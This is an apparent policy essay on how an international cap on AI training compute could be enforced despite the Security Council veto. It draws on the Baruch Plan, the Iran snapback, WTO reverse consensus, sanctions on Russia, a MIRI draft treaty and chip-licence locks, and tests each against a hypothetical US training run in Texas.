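Australia has no seat on the Council, so it would need a member to sponsor a resolution creating AI sanctions. The United States could veto that resolution. If the sanctions already existed, the American member of the sanctions committee could still refuse to add the company's name. Even if the American member allowed the listing, the US government would have to freeze most of the assets, because most of the company's money and staff are in the United States.

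An AI version of resolution 1540 would not solve this problem, because it would order the United States to pass laws on AI developers and then rely on the United States to enforce them. Resolution 1540 also defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The company in the hypothetical Texas case has a letter from the government approving its training run, so it would not be a non-state actor under that definition. Neither would a Chinese company with a licence from Beijing. Drafters could leave out that wording, but then both governments would read the text as foreign regulation of their own industries.

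The shared interest of the permanent members therefore makes little difference here. If the US government wants to stop an American company, it can use American law and doesn't need a Council vote. If it doesn't want to, it can veto whatever the other members propose. The Council would be useful mainly against a company that had gone abroad to escape its own government.

The Council could at least ask questions. Nine members can invite a chief executive to a meeting over American objections, but they can't compel attendance. The Council would also need someone to establish what happened, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation finds that it has difficulty attributing responsibility for AI-enabled risks with its existing mechanisms. In the Australian case, nearly all the early evidence came from OpenAI's logs.

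### Criminals and armed groups

The Council's tools fit best where it has already used them. If a branch of al-Qaida tried to make a pathogen with a stolen model, the sanctions committee could list the branch's members under existing rules. Resolution 1540 already requires every state to forbid such a project, whether or not it involves AI.

A criminal gang in a state with neither a veto nor a protector is the next best case. In October 2022 the Council voted unanimously to sanction Jimmy Chérizier, a gang leader in Haiti. No permanent member had a reason to shield him, yet he stayed free and the gangs went on to take most of the capital. He had guns and local income, and the government was too weak to arrest him. Sanctions might work better against a gang that trained large models, because it would depend more on outside suppliers, but a gang that only ran a stolen model would need much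 less from them.

The tools work poorly against criminals in Russia, which also has a veto. In 2022 hackers stole the data of about 9.7 million customers of Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer. Australia identified a Russian citizen, Aleksandr Ermakov, as one of those responsible, and in January 2024 it imposed sanctions on him together with the United States and Britain. They acted without a Council resolution, which Russia could have vetoed.

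## Removing or reversing the veto by agreement

Governments created the veto by agreement in 1945, and they could limit it the same way. They have tried withdrawing it for one subject, promising not to use it, making sanctions return unless the Council votes against them, and letting rulings stand unless every member rejects them. Each method leaves the decision to a group but is meant to stop the accused state from blocking it.

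### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling the atomic bomb. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada. According to *First UN Resolution Holds Lessons for Latest Nuclear Treaty* (Musto, 2021), the Soviet Union had agreed to the commission only on condition that it serve under the Council, where Moscow had a veto.

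In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Their report contained no penalties. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that the consultants intended the scheme to provide warning. A government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to threaten anyone, and the other members could use that year to go to war.

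Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, thought the warning might be as short as three months. He wanted penalties but saw that a permanent member could veto them. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He meant this to apply only to atomic energy.

This was a change of policy for the United States, which a year earlier had insisted on the veto because it would not let the Council send American troops into action without its consent. Baruch's delegation argued that the new rule was consistent with the Charter, since states would join the atomic treaty freely. It listed the violations that would count, such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. It also suggested that the treaty could widen the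 meaning of "armed attack" in the Charter's article on self-defence (Article 51) to include some preparations for an atomic attack, so that governments could act without waiting for the Council.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied in July that his government could not accept anything that would weaken the unanimity of the permanent members "in any degree". The Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the Council and relied on the veto for protection.

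The Soviet Union also objected to the order of the plan's steps. A survey of Soviet uranium came first, and the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end, on a date they never set. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped partway through and kept the survey results. Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which all states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own law. The Americans refused to disarm before inspections had begun.

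Each side later made small concessions. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote. According to Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, Baruch offered to limit the ban on vetoes to violations that the treaty defined in advance. The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946).

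But the plan, which would have limited the veto, also needed the Security Council's approval, and there the veto still applied. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) records that on 22 June 1948 nine members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. The Soviet Union's vote vetoed the plan. The Council then sent the commission's reports to the General Assembly, which in November approved the plan by 40 votes to 6 as the "necessary basis" for atomic control. The plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

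### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

Delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic" on the day of Baruch's speech, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, thought the clause looked to Moscow like an attack on the whole postwar settlement. The clause let the Soviet Union argue over the veto and avoid the harder subject of inspections. Shils, a sociologist writing in 1948, thought the Americans should have dropped the clause, if only to find out whether the Soviet Union would accept the rest, though he admitted that it might have refused anyway.

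Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that it would have failed in any case. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, while many American officials wanted the United States to keep its bombs. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

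Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation is more convincing because the Soviet Union also rejected the parts of the plan unrelated to the veto. In March 1947 Gromyko attacked international management of atomic plants as an attempt by American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy. Dropping the veto clause would not have answered that complaint, though it might have shown earlier that inspection was the real problem.

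Critics at the time, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, also argued that the veto was irrelevant because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Canada's delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, told the commission that using force against a great power "means war" whether or not that power had a veto. This argument, like the founders' defence of the veto, is convincing about force but weaker for a chip embargo, which depends on third countries.

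Suppose the inspectors reported the Texas run and the AI agreement had a clause like Baruch's, allowing nine votes in the Council to order a chip embargo on the United States even if the American ambassador voted against it. Under the Charter, her vote would still be a veto. The drafters would therefore also need each party to promise to treat nine votes in the Council as binding on itself. That promise could oblige the Netherlands, if it had joined, to stop selling chipmaking machines to American buyers, but it could not bind countries outside the agreement.

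### Promising restraint

Permanent members could also keep the veto and promise not to use it. In 2013 France proposed that the five do this in cases of mass atrocities. Fifty UN members would ask the Secretary-General to decide whether such crimes were taking place, and if he decided they were, the permanent members would not use their vetoes. France made an exception for cases that involved a permanent member's "vital national interests".

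France and Mexico turned the idea into a political declaration in 2015, and more than 100 governments have supported it. In the same year, a group of small and medium-sized states wrote a code of conduct for every government that sits on the Council, with or without a veto. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 governments have signed the code, including Britain and France. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the declaration or the code.

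Britain and France gave up little by signing. Neither has cast a veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution that criticised the US invasion of Panama.

A veto cast in breach of such a pledge still counts. Under Article 27(3), a veto depends only on whether a permanent member voted against the draft, and the Council's president cannot disregard a vote because it breaks a promise. The pledges are also political statements, so no court could enforce them. If a pledge were in a treaty, the veto would breach that treaty but still defeat the draft.

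American practice shows how loosely a government can interpret its own promise to limit vetoes. In September 2022 President Joe Biden told the General Assembly that Council members, including the United States, should use the veto only in rare and extraordinary situations. By the end of his term the United States had vetoed four draft resolutions on the war in Gaza and one on Palestinian membership of the UN. Because Biden had not defined "extraordinary", his officials could say that each case qualified.

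A pledge about AI could be more precise if the permanent members promised not to veto action on any breach of the cap that the agency's board had confirmed. They would then have less room to argue about whether a case qualified. In the Texas case, however, the American government has already approved the run on national security grounds. It would surely ask for an exception like the one in the French proposal of 2013, and that exception would cover the very case the pledge was meant for. Without the exception, the United States could still veto the draft and accept the embarrassment. The pledge would mainly help in borderline cases, where a government had no strong interest in the outcome and did not want to look dishonest.

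### Amending the Charter

Only an amendment to the Charter would stop a permanent member's negative vote from blocking a resolution. Article 108 requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt the amendment and two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members, to ratify it. Amendments recommended by a Charter review conference under Article 109 would need the same ratifications. Each of the five can therefore keep its veto indefinitely by not ratifying.

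Permanent members sometimes ratify amendments that they first opposed. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five had ratified the amendment by August 1965. They could accept it because it did not affect their vetoes.

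An amendment for AI would also need Russia's consent, which the other designs might not require. Russia builds little frontier AI, but its veto is one of its main sources of influence at the UN. It would have good reason to fear that an exception for AI would lead to others, and it could demand major concessions in return for ratifying the amendment.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

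The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with the veto in a cleverer way. Its negotiators wanted to lift UN sanctions and be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution. So the Council made the return of sanctions the default. Under resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously in July 2015, this "snapback" works as follows:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that another participant has significantly failed to carry out its commitments. This starts a period of 30 days.
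2. Within that period the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution passes, the sanctions stay off.
4. If it fails for any reason, including a veto, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions apply again when the 30 days end.

A permanent member can restore the sanctions on Iran by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted, so no permanent member can use its veto to protect Iran from them.

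The United States tried to use this clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disputed its right to do so, and the Council's president took no action. A month later the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored the announcement.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and the votes were the same. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

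Neither resolution got near nine votes in favour, so no Western government needed to use its veto. The rule still decided the result, because if the nine members who voted against Iran had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

Russia and China rejected the outcome, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. No court or official had the power to decide who was right. The clause had some effect, since the European Union restored its own sanctions within days, but Russia and China carried on as before.

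### A snapback for great powers

A similar rule could in principle work against a permanent member. The Council would adopt sanctions against any state that exceeded the computing cap, such as a ban on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment, and would suspend them while every state complied. After the inspectors' report on Texas, Japan could notify the Council. The United States would vote to keep the sanctions suspended, but if China voted against, the ban would take effect on the thirtieth day.

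Thirty days is short enough that the process could finish before a large training run does. A large run in 2024 took about 78 days, and the process would take 65 days even if it began with the 35 days that the Iran deal allowed for settling disputes. However, the inspectors would have to find the run early, and the developer might buy more chips to finish sooner.

It is harder to explain why the United States would vote for such a resolution. Iran was already under sanctions in 2015, and the suspension gave it relief. The United States and China are under no UN sanctions. A government can more easily justify to its citizens a deal that lifts sanctions than one that accepts them in advance.

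The two governments might consider reversing the veto if each could use the arrangement to punish the other for exceeding the cap. But under the rules of resolution 2231, either government could notify the Council of a violation that had never happened and then veto the resolution that would have kept sanctions off the other. To prevent this, the drafters would have to let a notification start the 30-day countdown to sanctions only if the agency's board had already confirmed the breach.

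Ending the sanctions would also be a problem. Once they had returned, only a new Council resolution could lift them, and China could veto it even after the United States had shut down the run. Sanctions against a permanent member should therefore end without another vote when the inspectors certify that the violation has stopped.

These changes would make the clause fairer but also make the agency's board much more powerful. A majority of 18 governments could then start an embargo on the world's largest economy. American officials who object to global control of AI would probably find that worse than the original clause.

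### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed most world trade after 1947, had a version of the veto problem. A panel of experts ruled on disputes, but a ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing government could block it. The European Community blocked two rulings against its restrictions on banana imports this way, in 1993 and 1994.

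The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the old arrangement in 1995, reversed the rule. Under what is called reverse consensus, a ruling now takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Even the government that won the case would have to agree, so adoption is practically automatic. The same rule applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate with tariffs.

Latin American producers and the United States brought the banana case again, and in 1997 the Europeans lost for a third time. They could no longer block the ruling. In 1999 the United States got permission to put tariffs on $191 million of European goods a year. Even so, the European Union did not agree to a lasting settlement until 2009.

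The United States has also backed down. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel, which he meant to keep for three years. The European Union and seven other WTO members challenged the tariffs and won a final ruling in November 2003. The EU had drawn up tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from states that Bush needed for his re-election. He lifted the steel tariffs in December, a few days before the retaliation was due to start.

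Bush said the tariffs had done their job, and American companies that used steel had also been lobbying against them. The ruling was still probably decisive, because it would have made the European retaliation lawful. But the case took about 20 months, and the United States owed nothing for the harm its tariffs had done in the meantime. A developer that could expect 20 months of proceedings before any penalty would have little reason to stop training.

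### How the United States disabled the appeals body

The WTO kept ordinary consensus for one seemingly routine task, appointing judges to its Appellate Body. The body had seven members, and three of them heard each appeal. American officials complained for years that the judges missed their deadlines and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. Other governments agreed with some of these complaints. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear new appeals.

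This gave losing governments their veto back. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the case by appealing to a body with no judges, which diplomats call "appealing into the void."

The United States soon made use of it. In December 2022 a WTO panel rejected its claim that national security justified its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Biden administration replied that it would not let the WTO decide what American security required, kept the tariffs and appealed the next month. The American government's letter about the Texas data centre makes the same argument, so the United States is unlikely to accept an AI agency's ruling more readily.

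By 2025, 130 WTO members had asked more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies, and the United States had refused every time. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute court of appeal for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

An AI agreement could use reverse consensus for its own penalties, but not for the Security Council's, because the Charter sets the Council's voting rules. After the finding on Texas, the agency would order parties to stop supplying the American developer. The order would stand unless all 35 members of the board voted to reject it, so one government could keep it in force even if the United States had persuaded the other 34.

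The drafters could also avoid the WTO's mistake by having a majority elect any judges, keeping sitting judges in office until their successors arrive, and letting a ruling take effect at once if nobody is available to hear an appeal. They should take the same care with the budget and the choice of inspectors, because a great power will look for any routine decision it can still block. It could also stop paying its share of the budget, which no voting rule can prevent.

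### The problem of prior consent

Great powers have given up the power to block mostly when they expected the new rule to be used against others. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and could count on a friendly majority in the Council. Russia and China accepted the snapback because it applied to Iran. France and Britain promised restraint after decades of not using their vetoes. When the United States accepted reverse consensus in 1994, it was tired of other governments blocking rulings it had won, and it expected to bring many more cases. It turned against the system after becoming the most frequent defendant.

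A cap on training would offer the United States and China no such comfort, since their companies are the most likely to exceed it. The best reason for either to accept an enforceable cap is fear of what the other might build. That fear would be enough only if each government believed that inspectors would catch the other's violations and that it would lose little by complying. The country in the lead has the most to lose. In 1946 that was the United States, which kept its atomic bombs during the talks.

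Governments can also withdraw their consent to these rules without leaving the institution. Russia and China treated the snapback as void while remaining in the Security Council, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body while remaining a member. But reverse consensus had operated for 24 years by then, and for much of that time American governments changed their laws and tariffs after losing cases. An AI agreement that lasted half as long might cover the years in which governments most needed it.

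The drafters can at least make withdrawal slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, only a little longer than the 78-day training run. If an AI agreement required two years' notice, the United States could not lawfully shut out the inspectors while the run in Texas was under way, and it would remain liable after withdrawing for any breach they had found.

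## Penalties that need no Security Council vote

A government that is thinking of exceeding the computing cap has to compare what it would gain with what it might lose. Call the gain from cheating B, the chance that somebody detects it d, the chance that a penalty then follows q, and the cost of that penalty C. For a government that weighs these calmly, cheating does not pay when

d × q × C > B.

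Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.8, q is 0.5, C is 100 and B is 30. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, which is more than the gain of 30, so the government keeps to the cap. If only the Security Council can impose the penalty and the government has a veto there, q falls to zero and so does the expected penalty, however good the inspectors are.

Other penalties would have to make up the difference. If d is still 0.8, the expected loss they impose after detection has to be more than 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5. The numbers in the table are also invented.

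| Penalty after detection | q | C | Expected cost | More than 37.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild but certain | 1 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Harsher, with even odds | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | No |
| Terrible, but hardly anyone expects it | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | No |
| The even-odds and terrible penalties together | | | 50 | Yes |

A mild but certain penalty can deter better than a severe one that nobody expects to be imposed, and weak penalties can add up.

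The formula assumes that a government can avoid the penalty by complying. If it expects the same sanctions either way, they give it no reason to comply. The formula also assumes that B is known, but a government that thought superintelligence would make it dominant might estimate B to be too high for any penalty to match.

Technical work on AI agreements has mostly been about detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violator. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres but much harder to track the top thousand. The data centre in Texas is large and the inspectors have already been inside, so the doubt there is about whether a penalty would follow a violation and how severe it would be.

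### Leaving the agreement in reply

The simplest penalty is for the other side to stop complying too. The United States did this to Russia over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including one about American launchers in Romania. Talks did not resolve the dispute. The United States put export restrictions on two Russian companies and began researching a similar missile; the treaty allowed such research. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia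 also suspended the treaty. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile of a type it had banned.

This penalty was slow and weak. Russia had five years between the accusation and the withdrawal, and by the American account it used them to deploy the missile, which it then kept. The withdrawal freed the United States to deploy such missiles too, but for several years it had few to deploy. Russia promised not to deploy first, and dropped that promise in August 2025. The threat of withdrawal was also a poor deterrent because the United States had a reason to leave that was unrelated to Russian cheating. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of this kind.

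An AI agreement could break down much faster. If the United States refused to stop the Texas run, China could start its own within days, provided it had the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see an advantage in this, because a side has less reason to cheat first if the other can respond at once and keep its lead small.

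China would also have selfish reasons to carry out this threat, so q is high. C is harder to estimate, because American officials who were confident of winning a race might not mind China's return to it. And if large training runs are dangerous in themselves, answering one with another would also endanger countries that broke no rules. Drafters could limit the damage by letting the injured side exceed the cap only with runs no larger than the violator's, and only until the violator stops.

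### Sanctions by a coalition

The sanctions on Russia since 2022 are the largest attempt so far to punish a permanent member without the Council. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others blocked roughly half of the Russian central bank's reserves, about $300 billion. They also cut off large Russian banks and stopped selling Russia advanced chips.

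In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. According to Russia's revised figures, it shrank by less than 2%, then grew by around 4% in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. Growth fell to about 1% in 2025. The government's oil and gas revenue dropped by about a quarter in 2023, partly because world prices had fallen.

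The controls on technology made Russia pay more for restricted goods but did not cut off its supply. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices Russia paid for restricted Chinese goods rose by almost 90% between 2021 and 2024, while other buyers of the same goods paid only about 10% more. The goods kept arriving through China, Turkey, the Gulf and Central Asia, and Russia was still fighting nearly four years after the invasion.

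Nobody can say how much better Russia would have done without sanctions, and a war that a president has staked his rule on is harder to stop than a training run. A developer that had to pay almost twice as much for its chips might well train less. But the coalition against Russia included the issuers of the dollar, the euro, the pound and the yen. A coalition against the United States would lack the dollar, and its most useful members would be Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which rely on American protection.

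A coalition against China would be stronger, but it has already used part of its leverage. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so it can't threaten to cut off chips it already refuses to sell. To use these controls as a deterrent, Washington would first have to relax them in return for compliance, then threaten to restore them. Refusing chips to countries outside the agreement would limit what they could train but do little about chips that American and Chinese companies already own.

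### Who may lawfully join in

A government can lawfully refuse to sell chips or issue visas unless a treaty obliges it to. Breaking a trade agreement or seizing another state's property needs a legal justification. A government imposing sanctions can sometimes defend such a step as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, meant to make another state stop breaking its obligations.

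Ukraine could take countermeasures against Russia because Russia had injured it, but it is less clear that Japan or Germany could. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the World Court said that wrongs Nicaragua might have done to its neighbours could not justify countermeasures by the United States, a third state. The 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the UN's expert International Law Commission, preserve the right of states that are not directly injured to take "lawful measures". The Commission did not specify whether these include countermeasures, but many governments have since acted as if they do. China and Russia regularly condemn sanctions that the Council has not approved, though both have imposed some of their own.

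Drafters of an AI agreement can avoid most of this dispute. The Commission cites disarmament treaties as agreements in which a breach injures every party, because each party gives up its weapons only if the others do. A cap on training works the same way. Drafters could specify that every party counts as injured and may suspend its trade commitments to the violator. Japan would then have the same right as China to act over the Texas run. It would still have to keep its response proportionate and end it when the run stopped.

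### Pressure between the United States and China

The United States and China used their economic leverage against each other in 2025. China mines about 70% of the world's rare earths and refines about 90%. These metals are used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the tools for making them.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 April | China answers new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them |
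| April | The United States restricts sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls |
| 12 May | The two sides agree in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days |
| Late May | The United States restricts sales of chip-design software to China |
| June and July | After talks in London, China promises faster licences. The United States lifts the software restrictions and says it will allow H20 sales again |
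| 29 September | The United States extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it |
| 9 October | China adds five more rare earths and claims control over some foreign goods that contain tiny amounts of Chinese material |
| 10 October | President Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff |
| 30 October | Trump and President Xi agree to a one-year truce |

Under the truce, China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the September rule and halved one of its tariffs. China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, and the United States kept most of its older chip controls.

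China had shown that it could make the United States withdraw an export control within weeks, without a vote, an inspector or an ally. The shortage of rare-earth magnets had stopped a Ford plant in Chicago for a week in May. Rare earths are probably the closest thing any government now has to the American hold over the pound in 1956. But this leverage weakens with use, because each use gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries. In July the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in the main American rare-earth miner.

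This kind of pressure has a serious fault as a way to enforce a cap on training. Each government was responding to the other's last move on tariffs, drugs and technology, not punishing the violation of an agreed limit. An American president who expected China to restrict magnet supplies in the next trade dispute anyway would gain little by stopping the Texas run. The threat would work better if China reserved it for breaches that an independent agency had confirmed.

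The ability to retaliate can also protect a great power that violates the agreement, almost as a second veto would. Suppose the Chinese training run in Inner Mongolia exceeded the cap and the United States responded by cutting off chipmaking equipment. China could then cut off rare earths. The two might settle as they did in October 2025 and suspend both penalties, leaving China with the finished model.

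### A draft treaty between the two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with enforcement in more detail than most proposals. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction.

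The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, a little below what some leading models of 2025 needed. For runs of more than 10^22 operations, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve in writing before training could start. Either inspector could therefore block a run, so this veto would work in favour of the cap. In the test case, the Texas developer would have started without approval, and Chinese inspectors would have a right to be in the building.

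The draft is much weaker once a government has decided to break the rules. Its Executive Council acts by consensus and starts with the United States and China as its only members, so either country can block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Either can also block a finding of a treaty violation or a call for sanctions, because the Council makes those decisions too.

| Step | Deadline |
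|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| It gives an explanation | 5 days |
| The Executive Council decides whether to inspect | None |
| The accused state opens the site | 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for the inspection |
| The Executive Council decides whether there was a violation | None |

The two decisions without a deadline are also the two that the accused state can block.

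The draft's commentary says that its challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty uses nearly the opposite rule. Under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. An AI agreement with a larger council could copy this. With only two members there would be nobody left to vote. (No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection under the convention, so a good voting rule does not guarantee that anyone will use it.)

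The block on inspections matters less for the Texas site than it would for a hidden one. All large clusters must be in declared facilities, which inspectors visit routinely. The treaty's technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. Both can also use satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum. China would therefore probably know about the Texas run even if the United States blocked every formal finding.

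#### Acting alone under Article XII

Article XII would then allow China, like any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden development, to take on its own what the draft calls Protective Actions, if they are necessary and proportionate. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. They are a last resort, so except in an emergency, a party should first try other steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

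A state that acts must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it still needs consensus. That rule, which protects a state accused of a violation, would also let China block a finding against itself if it had bombed the wrong building.

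The draft bases Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend it to a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it said it was preventing a future attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

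The parties could argue that they consented to Protective Actions in advance by signing. But the United States would surely withdraw its consent if China launched missiles at Texas, and many lawyers doubt that a treaty can authorise force against a government that objects at the time. Under Article 103 of the Charter, the ban on force also prevails over a conflicting treaty. Article XII also covers countries that never signed and so gave no consent.

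Escalation is the more practical objection. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how a government might convince itself to launch such a strike. It could reason that a limited attack on data centres would lead only to a limited war, since neither side wants a nuclear one, and that this risk was better than letting a rival build a decisive weapon. The government under attack might not share that reasoning. A treaty promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain the United States once missiles had hit the suburbs of an American city.

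The draft argues that states will use force to protect themselves whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that clear rules make the threat more credible and easier to restrain. That is fair for sanctions and perhaps for hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise predicts that rival states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, starting covertly. But for a military strike on the United States or China, C is enormous and q is close to zero, and both governments know it. Peter Barnett, who wrote the draft with three others, seems aware of the difficulty. His *The Closing Window* (2026) lists a lack of deterrence and enforcement among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes it as one of the few they could still reverse.

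The draft is firmer about withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Only Article XII enforces that duty, so the United States could keep its chips if it was willing to bet that the other parties would not use it.

### Chips that need continuing approval

The draft mentions a way to make a penalty more automatic. Governments could require new AI chips to have locks that would shut each chip down unless several governments kept renewing their approval. If a state left the agreement, the others could refuse to renew, and its chips would stop working.

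Such a licence would unlock a set amount of computing, after which the chip would shut down or run at reduced capacity until its owner got a new licence, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a licence could name the particular chip and carry an expiry date and a regulator's digital signature. The licence could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

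Suppose the chips in Texas have licences that last 30 days. If the agency's board confirms the breach and the foreign governments that sign the licences refuse to renew them, the chips lock within 30 days and the run stops, without anyone adopting a resolution. Like the snapback and reverse consensus, the lock makes the penalty the default, and it does not depend on customs officers or banks to enforce it.

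#### How many signatures

The result depends on how many governments have to sign. Take five approvers, of which the United States is one.

| Signatures needed to keep a chip running | Who can shut down the Texas chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Nobody, unless the United States agrees | The accused state signs for itself |
| Three of five | Any three governments that refuse together | Three governments could combine against a rival that has done nothing wrong |
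| All five | Any one of the other four | One government could hold everybody's computing to ransom |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the "any one" rule for some licences because it protects users from abuse, since disabling a device would take a consensus among the major states. That is a sensible safeguard against a vindictive government, but it also restores the accused state's veto. An agreement meant to bind the United States and China would need something like the middle row, and both countries would have good reason to resist it. Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, so that the others can't write rules that slow down only its chips.

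The length of a licence also matters. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example interval for updating the rules on a chip. With a licence of that length, a developer that renewed the day before starting a 78-day run could finish it before the chips locked. They suggest about a month for the first versions, which would be short enough to interrupt such a run. A licence that expired after a fixed number of operations would prevent developers from timing runs around renewals, but it would limit only the work done by each chip, so a developer could still use more chips to train the same model.

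#### What nobody has proved

Nobody appears to have tested such locks against a determined government. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that an update to existing chips' built-in software could add a basic version within a year, if the chips had certain common security features. It said attackers might defeat the locks, but that doing so might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

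Aarne and Petrie propose a more ambitious design, in which a tamper-proof case surrounds the chip and a separate processor enforces the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), from the same project, says that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing in its plan for a global "pause button", but concedes that the mechanisms that change the hardware are among the least ready to use.

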